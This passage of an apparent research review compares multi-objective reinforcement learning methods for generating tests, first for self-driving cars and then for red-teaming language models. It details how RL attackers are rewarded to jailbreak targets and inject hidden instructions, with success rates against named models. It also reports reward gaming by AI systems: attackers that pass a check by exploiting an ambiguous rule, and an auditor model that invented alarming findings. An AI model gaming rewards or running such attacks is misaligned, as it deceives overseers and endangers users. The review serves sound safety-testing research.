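EQL needs a weight vector even after training, but neither version of the paper gives the weights for the test episodes. Wu and colleagues say only that they froze the training-related parameters and left the rest unchanged. If EQL kept drawing new weights for each episode, as it does in training, its 100 tests on a road came from up to 100 different policies, while the 100 tests of the fixed-weight search all came from one.

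That alone could produce the main findings of the revision. Tests from many policies will usually be more varied than tests from one policy. They will also be less severe on average if some of the weights favour a requirement that is hard to violate. Several fixed-weight agents with different weights would probably show the same pattern, so the envelope update may not be the cause of the diversity result.

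The 2025 counts are weak evidence that the weights did vary. The 15 joint failures that EQL found on Road 2 had an average time to collision of 0.000 seconds. This figure is an average over all the steps of a test, so the car must have crashed in the first step nearly every time. An agent with a frozen network and constant weights should make much the same first choice each time it starts on the same road, and that choice should lead to a crash in most tests or in very few. A rate of 15 in 100 is easier to explain if only some of the weight vectors led to the choice that caused the crash. Randomness in the simulator or occasional random actions by the agent could also explain it.

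It also suggests that the 15 failures were nearly identical. The 2025 version did not measure diversity, so the 68 joint failures may come from only a few weaknesses in the car.

During training on Roads 2 and 4, both methods converged to similar values for time to collision and route completion, but in the tests on those two roads, EQL found 48 joint failures and fixed weights found none. On Road 1, however, the fixed-weight search showed no clear trend in time to collision during training, as one would expect if the baseline had failed to learn.

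A simple check that needs no further training is to run the trained EQL network with equal weights in all 100 tests and compare it with the fixed-weight agent. If EQL still found more failures, it must have learned a better policy for the same goal. If its lead disappeared, the variety of weights would explain the lead. A further test could then train a small weight sweep to see whether it produced as much variety as EQL.

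The papers do not make clear which test weights were used or how many training runs were done, but the code may. The GitHub page of Simula-COMPLEX, the group behind the study, lists the 2025 program, MOEQT, as a public repository, and the revised paper refers to a second repository called MORL. Both are worth checking before relying on the diversity result.

### From cars to chatbots

The driving task resembles a conversation in that the agent acts several times, the target responds after each action, and an early action can set up a later failure. EQL's envelope update can therefore make a difference. An attacker could use the same algorithm with few changes if it chose from 36 prepared types of message and let another program write the wording, but not if it wrote its own text.

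Measurement is much easier in a simulator, which records exactly where every object is and whether the car has hit something. A language-model judge makes mistakes that an attacker can learn to exploit. This might affect EQL more than a search with one weight vector, because some of EQL's random weights will put nearly all the emphasis on the least reliable judge, and the attacker will then learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. The driving study provides no evidence on this because its measurements contain no comparable errors.

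Joint failures also differ between driving and chatbots. A crash usually prevents the car from finishing its route, so an agent that causes crashes gets most joint failures without targeting the second failure separately. A chatbot that leaks a customer's data has no particular tendency to give bad financial advice in the same reply. Some pairs of chatbot criteria are that closely linked, such as "reveals personal data" and "reveals an account number", but the bank learns little more from a joint failure on those two than from a single one. The 2025 result is therefore weaker evidence about joint failures of unrelated criteria than a reader might infer from its headline numbers.

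Neither version of the study gave the agent a separate reward for violating both requirements in the same test. Such a reward is easy to add to either method, and it might well have changed the number of joint violations more than the choice between EQL and a weighted sum did.

A red-teamer should also avoid the possible flaw in the 2025 rewards. If a test ends as soon as the chatbot leaks data, and the attacker earns partial credit each turn for replies that come close to a leak, the attacker may earn more by continuing to get near misses than by obtaining a leak. The designer can prevent this by letting the conversation continue after a leak, or by making the reward for a leak larger than anything the attacker could still earn from near misses.

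## Replications and other multi-objective test generators

A 2023 driving experiment, like the EQL study, used the CARLA simulator and an agent that changes the conditions around a self-driving car. In this experiment, too, reinforcement learning seemed far better at finding failures than simpler methods. A second team repeated the experiment and found that reinforcement learning's advantage over random search came from the way the software counted collisions.

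### Six requirements, six separate goals

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, presented MORLOT, a testing program. The car under test had to stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, arrive in time and obey traffic lights. At each step MORLOT made one of 17 small changes, such as turning the steering wheel of the vehicle in front or thickening the fog.

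MORLOT combines Q-learning with many-objective search, a family of methods for generating software tests. In those methods, a goal might be to run one branch of a program, and a single test that reaches the branch meets the goal permanently. MORLOT treats each requirement as such a goal. It keeps a separate table of Q-values for each requirement and chooses actions using the table of whichever unviolated requirement earned the highest reward at the previous step. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, so if the car being tested is closer to the vehicle in front than to a pedestrian, MORLOT tries to cause a collision with the vehicle. After a collision, it saves the test and searches only for violations of the remaining requirements.

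This design accounts for the possibility that some requirements are impossible to violate. A tester who split the time equally among all requirements would waste the time spent on those.

Ul Haq and colleagues considered comparing their method with EQL but decided against it, because they see EQL as a method for competing objectives and regard their own objectives as independent. Their goal does differ from EQL's, since they need only one violation of each requirement rather than a range of trade-offs. But EQL doesn't require objectives to compete, and the requirements were not fully independent, since most collisions with the vehicle in front also involved a lane violation when Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment.

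In the 2023 experiments, which used ten four-hour runs on each of three routes, MORLOT found violations of more requirements than random search and two evolutionary methods did. The effect sizes against random search were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means that MORLOT always did better. MORLOT recorded at least one collision with another vehicle in 22 of its 30 runs, while random search recorded none in 30.

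### The collisions that nobody counted

Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and random search 20 times each on every route. In the code they found a setting, at first undocumented, that changed how the software detected collisions. For MORLOT, the simulator's sensors registered a collision whenever two objects touched. For random search, the default setting ignored the sensors and registered a collision only when the distance between the two objects' centres fell to zero. Two cars can crash while their centres are well apart, so the software missed many of the crashes that random search caused.

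The table shows the average number of violations in a four-hour run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random search was as good as MORLOT. They also found violations of a similar number of different requirements, with no significant difference on any route. Under the default setting, random search recorded no collisions with vehicles, as in 2023. The two evolutionary methods had also recorded none in 60 runs, so the same fault may have affected them, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun them.

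A red-teaming study could easily make the same mistake. If the judge reads every reply in the trained attacker's conversations but only the last reply in the baseline's, it will miss any leak that the baseline caused earlier. Every method needs the same judge, applied at the same points. It also helps to have a person read some of the baseline conversations that the judge marked harmless, especially when the baseline scores exactly zero.

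MORLOT did no better than chance because it hardly learned anything. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a state made up of rounded speeds and positions on a coarse grid, but according to Giamattei and colleagues, the code joined 19 continuous measurements into one label, so nearly every moment counted as a new state. A table of Q-values is useful only when states recur, and this one grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

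Neither study recorded a collision with a fixed object such as a traffic sign, but the reward for getting close to one was often high. After violating the easy requirements, MORLOT therefore spent the rest of its time trying to cause such a collision, which is the waste its design was meant to prevent. High partial scores for near misses could keep an attacker stuck on one criterion in the same way if the chatbot never leaks anything. EQL is less prone to this because its random weights keep returning it to the other criteria.

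### When learning did beat random search

Giamattei and colleagues then reduced the task from six requirements to one, avoiding the vehicle in front, and kept MORLOT's reward formula for it. Table-based Q-learning still did no better than random search, but deep Q-learning found about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes.

On the left turn, the agent found fewer crashes than random search. Because it was rewarded for closeness, it learned to steer its vehicle back towards the car, which rarely caused a crash there. Under random search, the vehicle mostly went straight ahead, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the lane, so the car ran into it.

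Deep Q-learning did less well on two other requirements. For lane-keeping, it did not differ significantly from random search on any route. For pedestrians, random search found significantly more collisions on two routes. Over all nine combinations of route and requirement, deep Q-learning was significantly better in two, significantly worse in three and not significantly different in four. The paper's abstract somewhat overstates these results when it says that the new agent "outperforms random search".

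Deep Q-learning tended to do best where random search seldom succeeded. On the two routes where it won, random search found about one vehicle collision per run or fewer, compared with eleven on the left turn. This is encouraging for red-teaming a chatbot that rarely fails. But Giamattei and colleagues did not run deep Q-learning on several requirements at once, so their study can't show whether it would still beat random search with several rewards.

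They also estimate that testing Deep Q-learning's lead for pedestrians on the left turn with adequate statistical power would take about 140 runs. After 20 runs, the lead narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0505).

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about MDPFuzz, a tool that tests programs trained to make sequences of decisions. The study added three new tasks and a random baseline, and varied the tool's settings in case the defaults had hurt its performance. A simpler method called Fuzzer consistently found more faults than MDPFuzz, and did so more efficiently. In both replications the more elaborate method lost its claimed advantage, though two studies are too few to show how often published gains disappear.

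For a language model, random search means sampling prompts from the attacker before any training. This baseline can be strong, since the untrained attacker used by Perez and colleagues drew thousands of offensive replies. Random search should get as many calls to the target as the trained attacker uses for training and testing combined. MORLOT's four hours included its training, but the EQL driving study gave random choice no extra tests to make up for those EQL used in training.

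### Counting distinct failures

A method can also beat random search by finding the same failure repeatedly. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tried to prevent this with INDAGO-Nexus, which searches for failures that are both likely and different from one another. They tested three agents trained by reinforcement learning: one drives a car along a track, one parks a car and one controls a walking humanoid robot.

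INDAGO-Nexus extends an earlier tool, INDAGO. Both use a small neural network, trained on records of the agent's training, to predict how likely a starting situation is to end in failure. An evolutionary search then mutates and recombines promising situations without running the simulator. INDAGO searches only for high predicted risk, while INDAGO-Nexus adds a second objective, the distance from the situations it has already selected. Its search produces a Pareto front of risk and distance, from which it selects one situation at a time. The simulator runs the selected tests at the end.

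Bartlett and colleagues counted distinct failures by grouping the failed tests according to how the agent had moved. In the driving task, the median number of groups over 50 runs was 5.5 for INDAGO-Nexus and 3 for INDAGO, a gain of 83%. In the parking task it was 7 against 5, a gain of 40%. In the humanoid task, both tools found only one group. INDAGO found more total failures in parking, 14.5 against 10, so counting only the total would have reversed the ranking for that task.

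In parking, the gain depended on how INDAGO-Nexus chose from the Pareto front. The figures above come from a version that picks the best compromise between risk and distance. Versions that picked the riskiest situation found only 3 or 4 distinct failures, fewer than INDAGO. A red-teamer who keeps two scores separate during the search but then selects by only one of them could also lose the benefit.

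The larger gain, in driving, is harder to explain. By the paper's measure, the failing situations that INDAGO-Nexus found were no more varied than INDAGO's (57 against 62), although the resulting failures were more varied. The number of distinct failures also differed a lot between runs.

Bartlett and colleagues did not test a weighted sum of risk and distance, so their results are evidence for rewarding diversity, but not for keeping it separate from the risk score. They also left out random search, relying on the original INDAGO study, in which INDAGO beat it.

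The INDAGO-Nexus search rewarded variety in the starting situations, but its failures were counted by what the agents did, so it could not score well merely by satisfying its own measure. A red-teaming study could usefully copy this by rewarding varied prompts and then grouping the harmful replies. It should group the replies from all methods together, so that a "distinct failure" means the same thing for each.

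### Listing combinations instead of tuning weights

Unlike MORLOT and INDAGO-Nexus, EMOOD looks for joint failures. Luo, Zhang and colleagues present the program in *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*. They used it on a prototype path planner from the carmaker Mazda. The seven requirements concern steering, distance to other objects, speed, red lights, lane-keeping and two aspects of comfort. The car either violates or meets each one, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations.

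EMOOD targets one combination of violations at a time, for example "too close to another object and speeding, but nothing else". It runs an evolutionary search for cases where the car violates only those requirements, starting with the most serious combination, all seven violations at once. After each round, EMOOD ranks the remaining combinations by how serious and how likely they are. It rates a combination as more likely if it has already found those violations together with others, and less likely if it has searched for a larger combination that includes them without finding one.

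Luo and colleagues compared EMOOD with random search and two simplified versions in two traffic situations. Each method could run 20,000 simulated tests, and the table shows the average number of combinations each method found over ten repetitions.

| Method | Overtaking | Turning at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| Evolutionary search, always for all seven violations | 18.8 | 22.8 |
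| Evolutionary search, targets in a fixed order | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

Changing the target accounted for 63% of EMOOD's lead over random search in overtaking and 79% at the intersection. Pushing for every violation at once was much less effective. EMOOD's lead was smaller at the intersection, where there were fewer variables to search and random search did well. Of the most serious quarter of the combinations, EMOOD found 1.9 in overtaking and 3.1 at the intersection, while random search found 0.1 and 2.0.

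The combinations also helped to explain failures. In one test the car slightly exceeded the speed limit, braked late for a crossing vehicle, turned too sharply and hit another vehicle. Luo and colleagues suspected that the planner gave too little weight to the speed limit, which they might not have guessed from a report of the collision alone. When they increased its penalty for speeding and reran the test, the car met all seven requirements.

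For red-teaming, the attraction is that a combination can express "a leak and bad advice in the same reply", which no weights on the two separate scores can. A list of combinations is also shorter than a sweep over weights in steps of 0.1:

| Criteria | Combinations of one or more violations | Weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 66 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 92,378 |

A tester with three criteria could use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each combination of criteria, with a reward for that combination, but a tester with ten would need an order of priority like EMOOD's.

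EMOOD's procedure would need changes for a chatbot. It sets the vehicles' positions and speeds before a test begins and does not react to the car, so it is more like an attacker that sends a single prompt than one that holds a conversation. The condition "but nothing else" is useful for diagnosis, but a bank would be unlikely to discard a reply containing a leak and bad advice because it was also rude. EMOOD can start with all the violations at once because it measures how close a car is to each one. An attacker whose judge returns only yes or no would probably do better to start with single violations and pairs.

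## Language-model attackers trained on one combined reward

The testing agents in the driving studies chose vehicles and pedestrians from a short list, but a language-model attacker writes text. Its designer must decide what counts as one action, and that decision largely determines whether EQL can be used.

### What counts as an action

| Design | State | Action | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
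| Whole prompt | The attacker's instructions | A complete prompt | Practically unlimited |
| Token by token | Instructions, conversation and text written so far | The next token | About 128,000 for a Llama 3 model |
| Turn by turn | The conversation so far | A complete message | Practically unlimited |
| From a menu | The conversation so far | One strategy from a prepared list | Often ten or so |

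Writing a prompt token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) produces the same text as choosing a whole prompt at once, but it poses a different learning problem. The attacker makes perhaps a hundred decisions, and the judge gives no reward until the target has replied to the finished prompt.

EQL has to score every available action. The driving studies had 12 or 36 actions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of twenty tokens, so EQL could not score every possible message.

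Treating a single token as the action is more realistic, since a language model already computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step. But EQL needs a separate value for every token on every criterion. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, a full output layer for one criterion would have about 525 million parameters, so twelve criteria would add 6.3 billion. A designer could compress these layers, but an envelope update that compared 32 weight vectors would still pick the highest of 4.1 million noisy estimates, which would make overestimation much worse.

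Exploration is also difficult. An occasional random action does little harm in a game, but if an attacker picked 5% of its tokens at random, 64% of its twenty-token messages would contain at least one random token, and many of those messages would make no sense.

Most designers avoid these problems with policy gradients. The attacker samples some messages, and the judge scores the target's replies. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in messages that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest, without comparing every possible action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common version, limits how much each update can change the attacker and usually uses a critic network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several attempts at the same goal, much as the Commonwealth Bank's attacker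 does.

The attackers below all learned from one combined score, though policy gradients don't require this. The actor-critic version of EQL that played Super Mario had a critic with one output per criterion, and a language-model attacker could use the same kind of critic.

### A value function for conversations

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, split the attacker into two policies. At each turn, a high-level policy reads the conversation and picks a "guide", such as a persona or a line of questioning. A low-level policy then writes the message token by token. Only the high-level policy receives the goal of the attack.

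A critic estimates how much a guide is worth over the rest of the conversation:

*Q*₁(*s*, *g*) = E[*R*(*v*) − *R*(*a*) + γ*V*₁(*s′*)]

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *g* the guide, *a* the attacker's message, *v* the target's reply and *V*₁(*s′*) the expected value of the conversation after that reply. *R* is the probability that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, assigns to "unsafe". The attacker therefore earns the most reward when its own messages look harmless and the target's replies look unsafe.

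Suppose the attacker opens with an innocent question that scores 0.05, and the reply scores 0.02. The immediate reward is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. If the question sets up a conversation with a value of 0.6 and γ is 0.9, its total value is −0.03 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.51. Training on the immediate reward alone would not encourage the attacker to ask it.

Belaire and colleagues trained both policies with PPO. But during training the low-level policy also writes several candidate messages, and the attacker usually sends the one with the highest *Q*₁. This is close to what EQL does, except that the attacker chooses from a few candidate messages instead of a vocabulary. If the critic returned one value per criterion and took a weight vector as an input, the envelope update could search over the candidates and the sampled weights together. With five candidates and 32 weight vectors, it would compare 160 estimates.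 The search would be limited to messages the attacker might write, and each update would need new candidates for the next turn, which takes computing time but no extra calls to the target.

One version of the attacker is even better suited to EQL because its high-level policy picks from ten templates (eight personas and two generic instructions) and fills in topics from the conversation. With two criteria, an EQL network choosing among these templates would need only twenty outputs. In conversations of up to 30 turns on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the template version succeeded about as often against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the version that wrote its own guides (96% of requests compared with 95%). Against GPT-4o, the template version did worse, at 43.5% compared with 55%.

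Another test suggests that learning to choose guides is worthwhile even if the writing never improves. Without training, the attacker succeeded on 2.1% of requests within five turns. Training only the high-level policy raised this to 40.7%, training only the low-level policy raised it to 47.0%, and training both raised it to 75.2%. These figures appear to come from the version that writes its own guides, so a version that picks guides from a menu might gain less. Still, letting EQL choose the guides while a fixed language model does the writing would be a sensible first experiment.

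The low-level policy has delayed rewards because the judge scores a whole message, while training needs a reward for each token. Belaire and colleagues remove a token from the message, have the judge score the exchange again and use the drop in score as that token's reward. They also remove tokens in pairs, since either of two words can be enough on its own to make a sentence harmful. The target doesn't have to reply again, but a reward vector would require this procedure for every criterion.

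When the target could see the whole conversation, the attacker succeeded on 41% of requests within five turns against GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 20% for the best competing method. But the study provides little evidence about weighted sums of safety criteria. Its reward gives the reply's harm a weight of 1 and the message's harm a weight of −1, and the only alternative Belaire and colleagues tested was dropping the second term. LlamaGuard also gives a single probability for all kinds of harm, so a reply that leaks data and gives bad advice does not necessarily score higher than one that only leaks data.

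The attacks were more diverse than any competitor's, with an average distance of 0.92 between them, compared with 0.72 for the next most diverse method. Belaire and colleagues did not reward diversity, and they attribute it to the exploration that comes with reinforcement learning. But their results suggest that the guides were responsible, because the low-level policy alone, also trained by reinforcement learning, reached only 0.55.

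### Adding novelty to the sum

The best-known attempt to get variety through extra reward terms is already somewhat dated. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used an attacker with only 137 million parameters. Its reward is a plain weighted sum:

*R*(*y*) − β*D* + λ₀*H* + λ₁*B*₁ + λ₂*B*₂

*R*(*y*) is the toxicity of the target's reply *y*. *D* measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from that of the original language model, and subtracting it discourages gibberish. *H* rewards randomness. *B*₁ rewards prompts that differ from all earlier ones in wording, and *B*₂ rewards those that differ in meaning. Beutel and colleagues, in their own replication, list the suggested weights as 0.01 for randomness and 1 for each novelty term.

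Hong and colleagues compared the curiosity-driven attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning, two ways of prompting an untrained attacker, and a method that rewards the attacker for drawing varied replies. They trained each reinforcement-learning attacker three times. When the target had to continue a film review, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as the others, and its prompts were the most diverse. Against two models that follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies than the others. The method that rewarded varied replies produced less varied prompts than the curiosity-driven attacker did, which suggests that scoring more criteria may not by itself lead an attacker to new tactics.

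They then attacked a version of LLaMA 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, and found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier rated as toxic. In one of the four examples in the main text, the user asks what kind of doctor they would be, and the model explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The other three replies are similarly confused or condescending, but few people would call any of the four toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts therefore exposed a weakness in the classifier rather than in LLaMA 2.

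Hong and colleagues varied only one weight, β. A higher β made the prompts more diverse but less effective, and no value made them both diverse and effective. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly also added some diversity, but less than the novelty terms did. When they added the terms one at a time, the reward for new wording improved both measures of diversity, and all the terms together produced the most diversity.

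The diversity came from new terms in the reward, and reweighting toxicity and *D* could not have replaced them. Neither score depends on what the attacker has already tried, so no weighting of the two can penalize repeating a prompt. EQL has the same limitation if its reward vector contains only scores for privacy and advice.

They did not vary the weights on novelty. They say that the weights need tuning, may depend on the model or task, and would ideally adjust automatically so that novelty does not dominate the reward. EQL could plausibly be used to train an attacker that takes the weights as an input, which would let a tester try different balances after a single training run.

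EQL, however, reuses stored reward vectors, and a prompt that was new when the attacker first tried it may not be new a thousand tests later. The program would have to recalculate the novelty score each time it reused a record, but the privacy and advice scores would still be valid.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In a system OpenAI published in December 2024, Beutel and colleagues first generate many different goals and then train one attacker to pursue them all. For the tests on unsafe text, a language model turned each of thousands of requests written by human red-teamers into a goal and a yes-or-no question. A language model judges the target's reply by answering this question, and the reward for that goal is the probability the judge gives to "yes".

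The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. The reward for an attempt is a product of four terms:

*R* = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt, and the difference term applies only to later ones. The similarity term keeps each attack close to an example written for its goal. Because the examples differ, this stops the attacks from all becoming the same. To measure differences in style, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each attack's numerical representation that describes the goal.

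They found that multiplying the reward terms was the most effective way to keep the attacker from neglecting any of them. An attack that scores 0.9 on success and 0.1 on difference has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the balanced attack gets a much higher reward.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5. Each trained method had three training runs and then made ten attempts at each of 654 new goals. General success means OpenAI's moderation classifier rated the reply unsafe. The goal's own judge determines goal success.

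| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | General success | Goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals and examples, one step | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Several steps | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Several steps, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

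Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on nearly identical attacks, which almost always worked. The curiosity method scored higher on measured diversity, but Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". Its success rate also varied widely between training runs (±42 percentage points). The comparison slightly favours the multi-step methods, since the others were not trained to make a series of attempts.

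#### What the average did to the second criterion

Goal success is the most relevant column for this report's question. The success term is itself a weighted sum, with half the weight on the moderation classifier's score for a reply and half on the goal judge's. The attacker learned to elicit replies that the classifier flagged as unsafe, but they were seldom the kind the goal required.

Averaging the classifier and judge scores in the success term can favor an attack that satisfies only one of them. Suppose one attack scores 0.95 with the classifier and 0.05 with the judge, and another scores 0.6 and 0.3. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the lopsided attack gets the higher reward. Multiplying the scores would give about 0.05 and 0.18, which favors the second attack. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative but do not report testing it. It might slow learning at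 first, when almost no attack satisfies the judge and nearly every product is close to zero.

The attacker may have failed because it learned the easier criterion first and stayed there, rather than because of a limit of weighted sums. Equal weights already favour joint success if the attacker can find it, since an attack that fully satisfied both the classifier and the judge would earn 1, twice as much as an attack that satisfied only one. Beutel and colleagues tested only equal weights, and a run with 0.8 on the goal might have done much better. In a separate task, where attackers hid instructions in the data that the target read, the goal's judge supplied the whole success score. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts. Although that task is different, it shows that an attacker can learn from such judges when there is no easier score to pursue.

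This would be a good place to test an attacker that borrows EQL's vector of scores and random weights, because the rewards, judges and baseline already exist. A sweep over three or four weights would show how much of the problem comes from the 50:50 split.

#### Where the diversity came from

The weights were not the source of the diversity in this system either. In a further test, training on the judges' scores alone left the attacks about as uniform as ordinary reinforcement learning did, while the similarity term made them much more diverse. Each variant was trained only once, but the result fits the rest of the study, in which the attacker did not respond to the judges, so using varied judges could not diversify its attacks much. Training over several steps added more diversity but made the attacks somewhat less successful.

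The "several steps" are separate attempts, which the target answers independently, rather than turns in a conversation. Only the attacker's record of what it has tried carries over from one attempt to the next. Beutel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so an attempt earns no reward for improving later ones. EQL's envelope update would therefore make no difference, as in a test with one prompt.

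### Why an attacker repeats itself

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attributes this uniformity to standard training, which maximises the expected reward. An attacker can do that by always sending its best prompt. If two prompts earn 0.9 and 0.8, the best policy never sends the second. The alternative is to train the attacker to send each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so it would send these two 53% and 47% of the time.

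EQL also maximises a combined reward, but separately for each weight vector. In a one-prompt test with fixed instructions, a fully trained EQL attacker that did not explore would send the same prompt every time for a given weight vector. If the convex coverage set contained only three prompts, a thousand different weight vectors would yield only those three. Fixed weights would yield one, so EQL would have an advantage, but a small one for a tester who wants hundreds of different failures.

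More recent results on diversity rewards are mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made an attacker more effective, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, the more successful ones were also more diverse, so effectiveness and diversity did not always conflict. An extra reward for diversity improved both in some runs, but it made training unstable and ruined other runs.

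With a weighted-sum reward, an attacker can earn novelty points for prompts that don't work. If the weights are equal, a completely new prompt that fails earns as much as a successful prompt the attacker has used before. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving an attack its diversity reward only if its effectiveness passes a threshold. One part of that reward favours strategies that are rare among attempts at the same goal, and another discourages repeated personas, framings and output formats.

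A weighted sum of separate success and novelty scores cannot express such a threshold. But a reward that includes the threshold is easy to calculate for each test, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. EQL could also use the threshold if the designer recorded the novelty score only for successful attacks and zero otherwise.

It is still unclear how often attackers collapse during training. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites one study in which an attacker lost diversity while training against a target that was also learning, and another that reported diverse attacks in a similar set-up. It also notes a parallel in reasoning models: reinforcement learning improves results when the model gets few attempts, but the untrained model solves more problems when it gets many. A red-teamer who can make many attempts should therefore check whether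 the untrained attacker finds failures that the trained one no longer finds. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports individual runs as well as their average, which is useful when runs differ as much as those of the curiosity method.

### Laboratory practice in 2026

The laboratories' recent reports describe more elaborate rewards, but none describes a weight sweep over safety criteria. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI's attacker, also called GPT-Red, is trained mostly on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the target reads, such as an email or a web page. Its reward depends only on the attack it finally submits.

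Each training environment has its own goal and reward. An attack earns zero reward if it breaks the rules of the test, for instance by altering something that a real attacker could not reach. For attempts to obtain forbidden content, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Two filters reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content or don't resemble a plausible conversation. A high harm score cannot make up for failing any of these checks. Wallace and colleagues give no weights for combining different safety criteria.

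Some environments set several rules, and the attacker can succeed by making the target break any of them. In one published example, the target had to keep a PIN secret, keep a password secret and avoid emojis and other symbols. An early attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker earned its reward without obtaining the PIN or the password. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. A reward vector would have shown which rule the target broke, but an attacker trained with EQL could have used the same trick whenever the rule against symbols had most of the weight.

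When GPT-Red's developers trained an attacker against a single target, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They got more variety by training it against many targets with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each. OpenAI's shorter summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the resulting system succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt-injection test, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

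An earlier OpenAI attacker targeted the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning suits this task because success is rare and may come only after tens or hundreds of steps. The target takes those steps as it carries out the hidden instructions, after the attacker has finished. Because the attacker makes no further decisions during that time, the delay alone doesn't make EQL's envelope update useful. The article does not disclose how the reward combines different criteria.

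In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Anthropic researchers Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it with a single score for how concerning its findings looked, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. A yes-or-no reward for identifying a planted behaviour led it to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target worked better, provided half the training was on targets with nothing to find.

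Rosu and Wang measured three qualities separately at the end. Their best auditor scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 although they had not trained for realism directly. In this case, training on one combined judgement improved a quality that had no reward of its own, the opposite of what happened to the goals in Beutel and colleagues' system. To use EQL here, a designer would need a separate verdict on each quality from every comparison.

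Like GPT-Red's developers, Rosu and Wang got more varied strategies by training against several models. Random reward weights might have a similar effect, since they also change the attacker's task from one episode to the next. A tester could check this by comparing an attacker trained under random weights with one trained under fixed weights, keeping the goals and targets the same.

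## Language-model attackers with constraints, changing weights or several goals

The attackers in the previous section learned from a reward formula that stayed fixed during training. A few others are closer to EQL because their designers let the weights change, kept some rewards separate or measured the results on several goals. Most trade success against diversity rather than one safety criterion against another, so they are only indirect evidence for a bank that cares about both privacy and advice.

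Success and diversity conflict. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attackers earned reward only for success. In all three runs, the attacks on each goal after 24 updates were 61% to 63% as spread out as the untrained attacker's, while the success rate kept rising.

### Success as a constraint

A tester has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, according to Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*. Their attacker, first released in 2024, therefore doesn't maximise toxicity. It maximises diversity, provided that toxicity is high enough on average:

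maximise E[*D*] subject to E[*s*] ≥ τ

*D* mostly rewards prompts that are new in wording or meaning, *s* is the probability a classifier assigns to the reply being toxic, and τ is the tester's target. A second constraint keeps the prompts readable.

Training adds the constraint to the reward as λ(*s* − τ), and changes the weight λ after each batch of prompts:

λ ← λ × exp(αλ(τ − *s̄*))

Here *s̄* is the average toxicity in the batch, and α is 0.2. If the target is 0.7, λ is 1 and the batch averages 0.4, the new λ is exp(0.2 × 1 × 0.3) = 1.06. If the next batch averages 0.9, λ falls to 1.02. This example leaves out a momentum term that smooths the changes. The steps get larger as λ grows, so an attacker that almost never succeeds would push λ from 1 to its cap of 10 in eight updates. In the run that Zhao and colleagues plot, λ reached its cap early in training.

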